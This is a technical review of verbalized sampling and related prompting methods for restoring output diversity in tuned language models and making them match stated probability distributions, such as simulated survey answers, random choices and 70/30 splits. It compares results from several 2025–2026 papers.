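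Call the candidates $y_1,\dots,y_k$ and their verbalized probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_k$. A weighted draw returns $y_i$ with probability $p_i$. A model that listed every possible response and wrote

$$p_i = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)$$

for each would therefore reproduce the base model's distribution exactly, even though it gave the same reply every time. If each written number were off by at most $\varepsilon$, each resulting probability would be off by at most $\varepsilon$ too.

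This proves that a written distribution can carry the base model's probabilities, but not that a model will write the right ones, because the proof sets them to the right values. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on how accurately the model writes these probabilities. Their theory gives little reason to expect accuracy, since a collapsed model should return the most typical response to a request for jokes with their probabilities. That response might contain a neat series such as 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, whatever the base model's frequencies are.

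The proof also assumes that the list includes every possible response. If five jokes together have 20% of the base model's probability, no weighting of those five can bring the total variation distance from the base model below 0.8. Repeated calls help in practice by producing new candidates, but only because real models are less collapsed than the proof assumes.

Zhang and colleagues add a looser explanation in the abstract of the version published at ICML 2026, where they say that asking for a distribution "relieves the pressure" to give one typical answer. This is plausible, but asking for a list would relieve the same pressure.

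### Comparing written probabilities with web text

The most direct test of the key assumption used a single task, naming a US state. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 for every possible answer with its probability, and averaged the probabilities over ten runs. They used RedPajama, a public collection of about 900 million web documents, as a stand-in for the models' pretraining data and counted the state names in it. The KL divergence between the verbalized probabilities and these counts was 0.12 for Claude and 0.13 for GPT-4.1. For a plain list, which gives all fifty states equal weight, the divergence was 0.44.

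Asking 500 times for one state gave a KL divergence of about 16 for Claude and 15 for GPT-4.1, mostly because some states never came up. KL divergence is infinite when the answers omit a state that the reference includes, so a finite value depends on the small number used in place of that state's zero probability.

The models wrote uneven probabilities and gave the high ones to roughly the right states. But California and Texas have large populations as well as many mentions on the web. A model that has learned which states are prominent could write similar numbers even if they were unrelated to how often its base version would name each state. The counts are also only a rough guide to those frequencies, since a search for "Georgia" also finds the country. A better test would sample many answers from an open base model and compare their frequencies with the tuned model's verbalized probabilities.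 Zhang and colleagues had a suitable pair of models in an experiment on poems, but they compared only diversity scores. They describe the states test as a proof of concept.

They also tested 40 questions of the same kind, such as naming a European country or a chemical element. For each prompt type, they collected 100 answers per question and counted how often each answer appeared, ignoring the verbalized probabilities. The average KL divergence from the RedPajama counts was 3.5 for verbalized sampling, 4.3 for a list and 14.4 for direct prompting. By this measure, verbalized sampling was only slightly better than a list, and its match was much looser than the figure of 0.12 suggests. That figure is close to a best case because it comes from one familiar question with a complete list of answers.

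Dice rolls show how the list format alone can make answers look random. Zhang and colleagues had models simulate 600 rolls of a fair die, and prompts that ask for several responses produced five rolls per call. The KL divergence from a fair die was 0.93 for direct prompting, 0.058 for a list and 0.027 for verbalized sampling. But if a model filled each list with five different numbers and always left out the same one, the divergence would be only 0.18, because each of the other five numbers would make up a fifth of the rolls. A real die would score about 0.004 over 600 rolls. The uniform distribution is also the easiest to ask for, and verbalized sampling does badly on some distributions with less familiar shapes, even when the prompt specifies them.

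### Gains over direct prompting and over a list

Zhang and colleagues compared direct prompting, plain lists and verbalized sampling across several tasks. The table gives results for the standard version, averaged over models where they tested more than one. The last column gives the share of verbalized sampling's improvement over direct prompting that a plain list also achieves.

| Test | Direct | List | Verbalized sampling | Share achieved by a list |
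|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, diversity score | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 66% |
| Stories, diversity score | 22.3 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 59% |
| Jokes, diversity score | 30.0 | 57.5 | 62.5 | 85% |
| Poems, human rating (1 to 4) | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 | 35% |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 | 6% |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 | 93% |
| Factual questions, valid answers found | 10% | 64% | 67% | 95% |
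| Donations, distance from human results (lower is better) | 0.390 | 0.287 | 0.198 | 54% |
| Maths accuracy after training on generated problems | 30.6% | 34.3% | 36.1% | 67% |

The creative writing experiments used 100 prompts per task, with 30 responses to each. The diversity score is one minus the average similarity between the responses' embeddings, expressed as a percentage. Verbalized sampling multiplied this score by about 1.6 for stories, 1.9 for poems and 2.1 for jokes.

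In one example, when a model was asked three times for a story beginning "Without a goodbye," it wrote each time about a woman called Elara who had vanished from her side of the bed. With verbalized sampling, it wrote stories about a friend's email announcing a move to Patagonia, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ collapsing behind the turntables.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded writing quality. Average scores fell by about one point for poems and jokes and three for stories, but some models lost more. Llama 3.1 70B dropped from 48.7 to 41.5 on poems and from 84.3 to 76.4 on jokes. The chain-of-thought variant did better on poems, raising average diversity to 25.8 and average quality from 61.9 to 64.7.

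The human ratings measure only diversity. Each task used one model and 30 pairs of responses per prompt type, and raters scored each pair from very similar to very dissimilar. For stories, raters saw almost no difference between asking for a list and direct prompting, whereas the embeddings showed a substantial one. Raters were judging the plots of stories and the rhythm and imagery of poems, which embeddings may capture poorly. The human ratings are the best evidence that verbalized sampling increases diversity beyond what asking for a list achieves. But most pairs received only one rating, and with only 30 pairs, a difference of 0.3 between two prompts could easily be chance.

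#### How much of the base model's diversity comes back

The experiment with a suitable base model used Tülu 3 70B, whose developers released checkpoints from successive stages of training. On poems, the base model had a diversity score of 45.4%. With direct prompting, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and to 10.8% after DPO, when it was 23.8% of the base model's score. With verbalized sampling, it stayed near 30% at every stage after the base model, and after DPO it was 66.8% of the base model's score.

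These percentages compare amounts of diversity. A model that can see its earlier poems in a list may vary the next one in ways the base model wouldn't, so the two-thirds figure doesn't measure how much of the base model's distribution came back. With direct prompting, diversity fell about 25 points during SFT and only 10 during DPO, so most of the loss came before training on preference pairs. Verbalized sampling avoided the later loss, but its diversity was still about 15 points below the base model's after SFT.

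Zhang, Wang and Soh found that changing the model can recover more variety than verbalized sampling alone. They gave the same verbalized sampling prompt to ordinary tuned models and to their hybrids, which are tuned models with some layers restored from the base model, and collected 128 answers per question from each. The hybrids gave the most varied answers in all three model families and stayed highly accurate.

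#### Simulated donors

The donation test compares the model's behavior with human data from PersuasionForGood, a dataset of conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to the charity Save the Children. In the simulation, the model being tested played the person asked to donate, and GPT-4.1 played the persuader. The tested model had a description of the real participant to follow and a $2 task payment it could donate from. At every turn it wrote several possible replies, and a program chose one.

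Zhang and colleagues compared simulated and real donations over 200 conversations using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. This is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, and it is 0 when the distributions match. Verbalized sampling reduced the average gap from 0.390 to 0.198. With DeepSeek-R1 the gap was 0.114, slightly smaller than the 0.119 of a small Llama model that they had fine-tuned on real conversations.

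However, the average difference between the simulated and real donation within the same conversation fell only slightly, from 0.649 to 0.625. The method made the group's donations more realistic without making the model much better at predicting what a particular person would give. That might be enough for simulating a survey, where the overall distribution matters most. The simulated donors also behaved less uniformly. One offered ten cents and then withdrew the offer because money for groceries was tight, whereas a directly prompted donor gave $1 and kept exchanging pleasantries.

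#### Generated training data

In the maths test, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition problems per prompt type. Another model solved them, and the researchers fine-tuned three small models on the problems and solutions. Problems from direct prompting lowered the small models' average accuracy from 32.8% to 30.6%, while those from verbalized sampling raised it to 36.1%, and those from its multi-turn variant raised it to 37.5%, the highest result. Asking for a plain list of problems also raised accuracy, by 1.5 points. The test is a useful check on verbalized sampling because it doesn't depend on a diversity score.

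### What the probabilities add

Asking only for a list produces most of the improvement in creative writing and nearly all of it on factual questions, as scored by the automatic measures. On poems, it scored slightly higher than standard verbalized sampling for two of the nine models, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The remaining improvement doesn't necessarily come from the probabilities either. The list prompt asked for a Python list, while verbalized sampling asked for JSON with labelled fields, so the two also differed in format. The chain-of-thought variant has no fair counterpart, because Zhang and colleagues didn't test a list with reasoning. When they scored diversity in creative writing, they kept every candidate instead of drawing one according to the probabilities, so the probabilities could only have helped there by changing which candidates the models wrote.

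One experiment in the paper suggests that the exact meaning of the number hardly matters. It compared seven definitions, including a percentage, a confidence score and two measures on which lower numbers indicate more likely text. Every definition raised diversity, and none had a clear overall advantage. The definition would probably matter more if models were carefully copying out a learned distribution. The results fit better with the idea that asking for any such number prompts a model to include less typical answers.

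The donation test is one of the few that used the model's stated probabilities to choose an answer. It compared a weighted draw from five replies with a uniform draw from as many replies as the model wrote. The uniform draw came closer to the human distribution for all nine models. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weighting, because the number of replies also differed, but it gives no sign that the weights helped.

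Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, a paper mainly about choosing the best model for each request. They used a prompt that asks for all possible answers. In an appendix, they added a request for probabilities to this prompt and changed little else. They also tested a version of Zhang and colleagues' original wording, with and without the request for probabilities, as a *system prompt*, the standing instructions that come before a conversation.

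*Diversity coverage* is the sum of the quality scores of the distinct answers, divided by the highest total that the same number of answers could earn. For a question with a fixed set of answers, this is the share of valid answers found. The table gives the measured percentages after 50 answers.

| Prompt | Fixed answers, Llama 8B | Fixed answers, GPT-4o | Open-ended, Llama 8B | Open-ended, GPT-4o |
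|---|---|---|---|---|
| List, in the user's message | 88.6 | 89.8 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| Same, with probabilities | 89.8 | 84.3 | 9.2 | 8.7 |
| List, in the system prompt | 72.0 | 68.1 | 8.9 | 7.3 |
| Same, with probabilities | 79.2 | 68.6 | 9.1 | 7.3 |

Adding probabilities improved Llama's result by 7 points in one case, worsened GPT-4o's by 5.5 points in another, and otherwise made a smaller difference. Even without the probabilities, GPT-4o did about 22 points worse on fixed-answer questions when the instructions moved from the user's message to the system prompt, a change that also altered their wording and format. Liu and colleagues concluded that verbalized sampling performs about the same as their list prompt, if not worse, and left it out of their main experiments.

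The test is limited because it used only two models, one small and one from 2024, and asked for every answer at once instead of five at a time. Diversity coverage also doesn't account for how often each answer should appear, so it can't test verbalized sampling's main theoretical advantage, that its weights might reproduce an uneven distribution. That advantage doesn't matter to someone who just wants many different ideas, though, and a plain list is simpler.

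Some researchers already use the term "verbalized sampling" for something close to a list. In *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle email, it refers to a method in which one call produces six rewrites of a request, each with an assigned framing. A program discards the rewrites that fail fixed checks, then picks the one whose opening words have appeared least often. The program does not use probabilities stated by the model.

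### The cost of listing

Both methods make the model write several answers in one reply, which can lower their quality. For each request in a set from real users, Liu and colleagues chose a model at random and collected 50 answers. When they asked for one answer at a time, about 14 of the 50 were distinct, with an average quality of 4.9 on a ten-point scale. When they asked for all possible answers, 28 were distinct, but average quality fell to 3.7. Quality also declined further down each list. On a second set of requests, the answers were about a third as long.

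Hu, Tandon and Arora (2026), in *DIVERGE*, report a similar problem when a model answers questions using documents retrieved from the web. Prompts meant to increase diversity, for which they cite verbalized sampling, gave only limited gains and substantially lowered quality. They were introducing a competing method, so they had less reason to get the best out of the prompts. But answers that need evidence are a harder test than jokes, since an unusual answer may have less support in the documents.

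Verbalized sampling didn't reduce accuracy on short factual questions. Zhang and colleagues gave models 300 such questions from SimpleQA and checked the candidate with the highest verbalized probability. It was right 32.9% of the time, compared with 31.0% for direct prompting and 31.3% for a list. With reasoning, verbalized sampling reached 34.8% and direct prompting 34.2%. Asking for several guesses therefore needn't make the best guess worse, but the result doesn't show whether the verbalized probabilities are calibrated.

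They also sent 353 harmful requests to six models. The models refused 98.2% of the time with direct prompting, 97.2% with a list and 97.5% with standard verbalized sampling. The refusals became more varied. For example, when asked about starting a forest fire, one model gave a plain refusal, a legal warning and an appeal to protect nature.

### Newer models

Zhang and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, and it isn't clear how the gains carry over to current ones. They report that more capable models benefit more, with large models gaining 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as small ones. They base this on two comparisons, GPT-4.1 with GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The individual results support the trend only for poems, and even then GPT-4.1 gained less than GPT-4.1-mini from the standard prompt (4.6 points against 6.4). On stories and jokes, the larger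 model in each pair gained slightly less than the smaller one.

Models that reason before answering might also need the method less. With direct prompting on jokes, DeepSeek-R1 scored 56.2 for diversity and o3 scored 49.2, while the other eight models scored between 17 and 30. Verbalized sampling raised R1's score by only 10 points and o3's by 17, compared with 33 to 43 for the rest. But reasoning didn't prevent collapse on poems, where R1 scored 12.4 with direct prompting and 28.0 with verbalized sampling.

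More recently, Liu and colleagues tested plain lists by giving their prompt for all possible answers to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, only 24 to 27 of the 50 answers collected per request were distinct. Each reply contained about seven answers, so much of the repetition probably came from overlap between separate calls. Verbalized sampling with five candidates per call has the same problem, because the model can avoid repeating earlier answers only when they are in its context.

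## Steering outputs toward a stated distribution

Some tasks require answers in particular proportions, not just variety. A game designer may want a character to attack 70% of the time and retreat 30% of the time. A researcher who uses a model in place of survey respondents wants its answers to split the way the public's do. In both cases, the error is the total variation distance (TV) between the model's output distribution and the target.

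Tuned models are usually far better at writing down a distribution over answers than at producing answers that follow it. The most reliable remedy is therefore to have the model write down the distribution and an ordinary program sample from it.

### The same answer 200 times

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and sent the prompt 200 times at temperature 1. GPT-4o answered A every time. When they swapped the probabilities, it answered B every time, so it followed the instruction only to the extent of choosing the likelier option. Another target put half the probability on 1, half on 5 and none on the numbers between. GPT-4o always answered 1, so it avoided the numbers with zero probability but did not split its answers evenly between 1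 and 5.

Always answering A would be sensible if the task were to guess a single draw from a distribution of 70% A and 30% B. That strategy is right 70% of the time, while guessing A and B at random in those proportions is right only 58% of the time. Training that rewards one best answer therefore favours repeating it.

The collapse was already there in the token probabilities. Without the instruction, A's logit was 6.5 above B's. With the instruction, the gap grew to 14.75, which makes A about 2.5 million times as likely as B. A temperature near 17 would turn that gap into a 70/30 split, but the service allows at most 2. GPT-4o did no better when asked simply for a random integer from 1 to 100. It gave 42 in 78% of calls, and when the prompt ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls.

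Post-training makes this worse. Jang and colleagues tested each released stage of OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on five simple targets. The average TV was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. In three other families, the base models scored 0.19 to 0.20 and the tuned versions 0.34 to 0.54. The base models weren't good samplers either, and all three failed on the two uneven five-way targets.

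One weakness of these comparisons is that the base models saw three worked examples in the prompt and the tuned models saw none. Jang and colleagues removed this difference in a further experiment by keeping the prompt fixed and adding varying amounts of the weight change from tuning to the base model. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average TV rose from 0.198 with none of the change to 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125% of it. Extra pretraining on code didn't hurt. This is good evidence that instruction training causes much of the damage, though it doesn't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning.

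Newer models differ widely in how closely they match a stated distribution. On the same five targets, GPT-5.4 had an average TV of about 0.29 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 0.47. Claude answered 47 in all 200 calls that asked for a number from 1 to 100, whereas GPT-5.4 used 59 different numbers. A good score on one target can be luck. The tuned Llama-3.1-8B came within 0.02 of the 70/30 split but was off by 0.41 on a fair coin.

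### Describing instead of drawing

Jang and colleagues then tried ten prompts on GPT-4o with the five targets. Eight asked for one answer per call, and their average TV ranged from 0.43 to 0.52. It made little difference to tell the model how far its earlier answers had strayed from the target, to name the bias and tell the model to counteract it, or to supply 20 examples in the right proportions.

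The other two prompts asked for the whole distribution, either as a list of 20 draws or as probabilities that a program then sampled from. Both gave an average TV of 0.03. A perfect random number generator would average about 0.04 on these targets over 200 draws, so essentially no error remained.

However, GPT-4o wrote the items in nearly the same order each time, so the lists had the right counts but weren't random. Taking only the first item from each list would again produce one repeated answer.

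A model's description of a distribution is also weak evidence of knowledge when the prompt contains that distribution, because GPT-4o could copy "70%" and "30%" from the prompt. The survey test is stronger evidence because the model had to supply the numbers itself.

### Simulated survey respondents

Jang and colleagues used 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, each with answers on a five-point scale. In the usual method, *silicon sampling*, researchers give the model a short description of a person, ask the question, and repeat this for many people. With 100 such personas per question, GPT-4o's pooled answers had an average TV of 0.46 from the real results. Asking for the population's distribution in a single call, without personas, gave a TV of 0.22.

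Personas built from the actual respondents to each question still gave a TV of 0.48, so the choice of personas doesn't explain the error. The problem was that answers varied too little for a given persona. In 57 of 100 combinations of persona and question, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 50 repeated calls. Even on the 25 questions where GPT-4o's written distribution was least accurate, it had a TV of 0.34, against 0.49 for the personas. Pew publishes its results, so the model may have seen some of them in training, and the advantage of the written distribution could shrink on a new question or a less studied population.

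Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) reported the same finding earlier in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. They compared ways of getting a group's opinions out of five models, using political surveys, cross-national surveys and book ratings. When the models wrote out the distribution, the average total variation distance (TV) was 0.23 to 0.29. When they wrote a sequence of 30 simulated answers, it was 0.28 to 0.33. The probabilities they gave to the answer letters did worst, at 0.46 to 0.55. Ordinary sampling from these models was therefore less accurate than giving every option an equal share, which would have scored 0.36.

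The 30-answer sequence's error was 9% to 44% larger than the written distribution's, depending on the model. Meister and colleagues call this difference the knowledge-to-simulation gap. Part of it is chance, since even 30 answers drawn from the survey distribution itself would miss it by 0.115 on average. Temperature scaling the token probabilities cut GPT-4's error from 0.55 to 0.27 but barely helped Llama 3 70B, whose error fell from 0.50 to 0.47.

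#### How much of the advantage is flatness

A written distribution can also score well because it is flat. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) found in *Speak vs. Know* that one model's written distributions were closer to Mongolia's answers in the World Values Survey than to those of almost any other country, although the model had seen virtually no Mongolian text. Mongolian answers are spread almost evenly over the options, so a flat guess fits them. On a scale where 1 is perfectly even, the human answers had an average entropy of 0.77, the written distributions 0.83 to 0.87, and the token probabilities 0.17 to 0.51.

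For each of three models, written distributions and token probabilities gave top answers that were about equally close to the public's. This suggests that writing the distribution down mainly corrects overconfidence and adds little knowledge of what people think. Correcting overconfidence is still a real improvement, but this result should make us cautious about TV scores reported without the score for giving every answer an equal share.

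On 37% of questions, the top answer in the written distribution also differed from the answer the model would give. Liu, Kaneko and Chu propose a weighted average of the written and token distributions. Across six models and three datasets, this raised agreement with the model's own top answer from 72% to 96%, but also raised the TV distance from human opinion from 0.29 to 0.34. The average is therefore useful for studying how a deployed model will behave, while the written distribution alone is better for predicting survey results.

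#### Predicting individuals and predicting a population

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on economic games and a personality questionnaire, using records from thousands of people. It built each simulated population by pooling a model's answers about individuals. The standard deviation of the pooled answers was 0.53 of the human figure for Claude Opus 5 and 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the other leading general-purpose models in between. Centaur-70B, which its developers fine-tuned on psychology experiments, reached 0.93, but Claude's average answer was closer to the human average than Centaur's.

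This narrowness may come from predicting each person's most likely choice rather than from a failure to sample. Suppose 60% of players give $1, 20% give nothing and 20% give $2. With no other information, the best guess for every player is $1, and a pool of those guesses has no spread. Many of the tasks asked for a prediction about a particular person, and even a forecaster who made the best possible guess each time would produce too narrow a population on them. The result does show that accurate predictions of individuals don't guarantee an accurate population. Huang and colleagues ranked Claude Opus 4.6 third of the 20 models on individuals and ninth on distributions.

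#### Perturbing the prompt

A written distribution is no use to someone who needs a separate answer from each simulated person, for instance because the next step of a simulation depends on it. For such cases Jang and colleagues propose Prompt-Perturbed Argyle, named after the lead author of an early silicon sampling paper. It still makes one call per persona but varies the wording from call to call. For each persona, the program goes through these steps:

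1. It picks one of four orders for the answer options at random.
2. It picks one of three phrasings of the question at random.
3. It picks one of three places for the persona at random, such as the system prompt or the user's message.
4. It sends the resulting prompt once.

The program then pools the answers from all the personas.

The table gives the average TV from the Pew results on the 100 questions.

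| Model | Fixed prompt, 100 personas | Perturbed prompts, 100 personas | Written distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

For GPT-4o, the error fell by 21%. Changes to the order and phrasing produced nearly all of this reduction, and changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect.

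Shuffling the answer options could improve a model's scores without recovering anyone's opinions. A model that always picked the first option would spread its answers evenly, and an even spread scores better than a collapsed one on most questions. Jang and colleagues checked for this by comparing simulated Democrats with simulated Republicans. With perturbation, the correlation between the simulated party gaps and the real ones rose from 0.57 to 0.68, and the share of questions where the simulated gap had the right direction rose from 64% to 76%. Random noise wouldn't produce these gains, so some of the recovered variation is meaningful. On eight questions with only two options, though, perturbation raised Qwen2.5's error from 0.15 to 0.22, as one would expect if it also pushes answers toward an even split.

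### When someone can exploit the bias

Sampling errors matter more when another party benefits from predicting the model than they do in surveys. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini and Qwen models for 1,024 independent draws from each of three simple distributions: the digits 0 to 9, the interval from 0 to 1, and a bell curve. They ran goodness-of-fit tests, which give the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the observed one if the draws followed the target distribution. The highest probability across all models and distributions was about $10^{-42}$. Changing the temperature or truncation settings did not make the draws match the targets.

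With 1,024 draws these tests can reject even a modest bias, so they don't measure how much it matters. Another of their experiments does. They told a model to act as a security patrol that inspects one of four servers on each request, choosing each with equal probability. An attacker who has watched for a while attacks the server with the lowest inspection rate, so if the model inspects server $i$ with probability $p_i$, the attack succeeds with probability

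$$1 - \min_i p_i$$

Inspecting servers A, B, C and D equally often holds the attacker's success rate to 75%, the lowest rate possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected C 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and almost never inspected A or D. The attacker succeeded 99.9% of the time. With Gemini 3 Flash, the attacker succeeded 96.6% of the time, even though the prompt stated the even split and the reason for it.

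The bias depends partly on wording. When Gu and colleagues asked a model for a random choice among left, right, up, down and fire, it favoured "up", but after they reordered the list, it favoured "left" and "right". They also found that when tuned models chose a digit without any reasoning, Qwen3-8B and OLMo3-7B-Think put 66% and 69% of their first-token probability on a single digit, while their base versions put no more than 14% on any digit. This difference agrees with Jang and colleagues' comparison of training stages.

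### Mapping a random number to a 70/30 choice

The simplest remedy is to draw from the written distribution outside the model. Verbalized sampling with a weighted draw does the same thing, and its prompt scored about as well as Jang and colleagues' on their survey questions (0.23 against 0.22). To choose between A at 70% and B at 30%, a program does the following:

1. It lays the options along a line from 0 to 1. A covers the stretch from 0 to 0.7, and B covers the rest.
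2. It draws a number $u$ that is equally likely to fall anywhere on the line.
3. It returns the option whose stretch contains $u$. If $u$ is 0.42, the answer is A, and if $u$ is 0.83, the answer is B.

Since A covers 70% of the line, it comes up 70% of the time. The same rule works for any number of options. With shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the boundaries are at 0.5 and 0.8, so a $u$ of 0.64 selects the second option. One model call is enough for any number of draws, and any remaining bias comes from the written probabilities.

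The model can also do the last step itself if the prompt supplies $u$, which helps when the choice belongs inside a longer reply. Gu and colleagues gave Qwen3 models a random number and asked them to turn it into a digit from 0 to 9. The results passed the goodness-of-fit test for every model with at least 4 billion parameters and failed for those with 0.6 and 1.7 billion. Sampling from a bell curve takes more arithmetic and required a model with 8 billion parameters. These models also handled uneven splits such as 20%, 40%, 30% and 10%. So these models could follow the rule but lacked a source of random numbers.

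They can't make up for that by generating $u$ themselves. One of the eight unsuccessful prompts that Jang and colleagues tried told GPT-4o to state the stretches, generate a random number from 0 to 1, and apply the rule. For the 70/30 target, GPT-4o applied the rule correctly every time, but its numbers all lay between 0.23 and 0.65, so they all fell in A's stretch.

A code tool is not a fully reliable source of random numbers. Gemini models wrote sensible code to draw a random integer, but each call started a new session, and the results were nearly identical across calls. Gu and colleagues suspect that the environment was fixing the generator's starting value, or *seed*. Telling the models to seed the generator from the current time solved this for Gemini 3.0 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 models sometimes left out that line of code. Even with time-based seeds, calls made at almost the same moment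 could favour certain numbers. Gu and colleagues suggest a sampling tool that keeps its state between calls. If an ordinary program controls the calls, an even easier solution is for that program to draw $u$.

### Building randomness from a string

Someone with only a chat window may have no program to draw random numbers. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) get usable randomness from the model itself by prompting it to write a random string first and then manipulate the string to choose an answer.

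For a 70/30 choice between A and B, the model might write "k7Q2xm". Computers store each character as a number, and these six are 107, 55, 81, 50, 120 and 109, which add up to 522. If a sum ending in 0 to 6 means A and one ending in 7 to 9 means B, the answer is A. If the final character were "t", which is stored as 116, the sum would be 529 and the answer would be B.

This works better than inventing a single number because small biases in many characters tend to cancel. Take a fair coin, where an even sum means heads and an odd sum means tails. If $p_i$ is the probability that character $i$ has an even number, and the characters are independent, the distance of the result from 50/50 is

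$$\tfrac12\prod_{i=1}^{n}|2p_i-1|$$

With $p_i = 0.7$ for every character, a one-character string misses by 0.2 and a five-character string by only 0.005. In practice, each character depends on the ones before it. Misaki and Akiba prove a related bound for this case, using a more complex formula than a sum and assuming that no character is nearly certain given the earlier ones. If the model wrote the same string in every call, any calculation on that string would give the same result each time.

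They tested five models with 100 calls per target and ten repetitions, and measured the error by Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence that compares each distribution with the average of the two and ranges from 0 to about 0.69. On a coin with a 30% chance of heads, GPT-4o's error fell from 0.117, the score for always answering tails, to 0.010. This is a large improvement but still inaccurate, roughly the error of a coin that lands heads 43% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, went from 0.070 to 0.0015, as good as the 0.0019 of a real random number generator. Prompts can therefore do more than Jang and colleagues conclude from their eight failures, even with GPT-4o, as long as the model doesn't have to produce all the randomness in one step.

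DeepSeek-R1 also had to choose among up to 64 words. Rewording the prompt and shuffling the options worked well when all the words were meant to be equally likely, but not when one was meant to come up half the time. The string method worked in both cases, as did a random string supplied from outside, though the outside string was somewhat less accurate on the uneven targets. In rock-paper-scissors against ten programs built to exploit patterns, the string prompt produced roughly even results over 100-game matches, whereas a plain instruction to play randomly led to losses.

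The method is useful for open-ended requests, where an outside random number is hard to use because there is no list of options to choose from. On NoveltyBench, which collects eight answers to each such request, DeepSeek-R1 gave an average of 4.7 distinct answers when told to be diverse and 6.2 with the string prompt. It often wrote a list or a template and used the string to fill in the parts. The string prompt makes replies longer, and models below about 8 billion parameters may get the arithmetic wrong. One larger model, QwQ-32B, sometimes used only the first character of the string, which carries that character's bias into the answer.

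### Accepting or rejecting a proposed answer

Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, adapt a classical statistical method called rejection sampling. A program proposes an answer from a distribution that is easy to draw from, and the model decides whether to keep it. In general, if $P$ is the target and $Q$ the distribution of proposals, the model should keep a proposed answer $x$ with probability

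$$\frac{P(x)}{M\,Q(x)}$$

where $M$ is the largest value of $P(x)/Q(x)$ for any answer.

For the 70/30 target with proposals from a fair coin, $M$ is 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. The steps are then:

1. The program flips the fair coin to propose A or B.
2. The prompt gives the model the target, the proposal distribution and the proposed answer, and asks it to accept or reject.
3. The model should always accept A. It should accept B with probability $0.3/(1.4 \times 0.5)$, or 3/7.
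4. After a rejection, the program flips again.

Out of 14 flips, this keeps on average all seven As and three of the seven Bs, which gives 70/30.

Xiao and colleagues tested 101 target probabilities for the answer 1, from 0% to 100%, with 100 draws for each and four wordings of the target. For Llama 3.1 70B, the average total variation distance (TV) was 0.20 when the model drew directly and 0.06 with verbalized rejection sampling. The method also reduced the error for the other three models. Improving the wording alone helped less. Stating both probabilities instead of one halved Llama's error, but the best wording and the effect of longer reasoning varied by model.

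The procedure helps even though accepting B three times in seven is itself a biased coin flip, partly because the program's fair coin supplies some of the randomness. If the model always accepts A and accepts B with probability $a$, the final share of A is $1/(1+a)$. Raising $a$ by 10 points from the correct value lowers that share by only about 5 points, so the procedure roughly halves the model's error in this example. It can't fix a complete collapse. A model that always rejected B would return A every time, and one that always accepted B would return a 50/50 split. The method also needs a program with a random number generator, which could draw from the target directly. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that one could bypass the model, and their method is more interesting as evidence about what models can do than as a practical tool.

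### Showing the model its earlier draws

Including a model's earlier answers in the prompt can keep its overall frequencies close to the target distribution. When Gu and colleagues added all previous draws to each new prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the digits 0 to 9 at reasonably even rates. But it tended to avoid digits it had just used, much as people expect heads after a run of tails. With only the last draw in the prompt, it alternated between low digits and 7. Asking for all 1,024 draws in one reply also sometimes gave even totals, but the values could repeat every ten items, and the model wrote the wrong number of them. None of these methods produced a correct bell curve.

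For a dataset that should contain 70 examples of one kind and 30 of another, a model that adjusts for its earlier outputs is better than a truly random one, which would often miss by four or five. For the security patrol, this adjustment would be a mistake because an attacker could use previous moves to predict the next one. The calls also have to run one after another. Ready-made examples are different from the model's own history. The 20 correctly proportioned examples in Jang and colleagues' prompt left GPT-4o's error at 0.50.

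### Where the remedies run out

All the evidence so far for writing down a distribution comes from models with at least 7 billion parameters. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) used the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B and found that the written probabilities also failed.

Given a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, the model put 68% on heads. Arabi and colleagues then tested it on 100 targets from five families of distributions, such as the highest roll among several dice. They measured *excess TV*, which subtracts the TV a perfect sampler would show by chance. The median was 0.589 for ordinary draws and 0.518 for verbalized sampling. The best training-free method, picking the ideal temperature for each target, lowered the median to 0.478, which removes only 19% of the error. Even that result is optimistic, because choosing the temperature required knowing the answer. When the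 model wrote out probabilities, its lists had a median TV of 0.71, so they were as wrong as its draws.

This seems to contradict Jang and colleagues, who found written distributions nearly perfect, but the models and tasks differ. GPT-4o had to restate two to five percentages, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model had to write probabilities for longer lists of outcomes from less familiar distributions. In most families, the smaller model could name the family and parameters for at least 90% of the targets, but that is much easier than writing a probability for every outcome. Most of the prompts stated the probabilities, so calculation can't be the only difficulty. A model this small may lose track of a long list.

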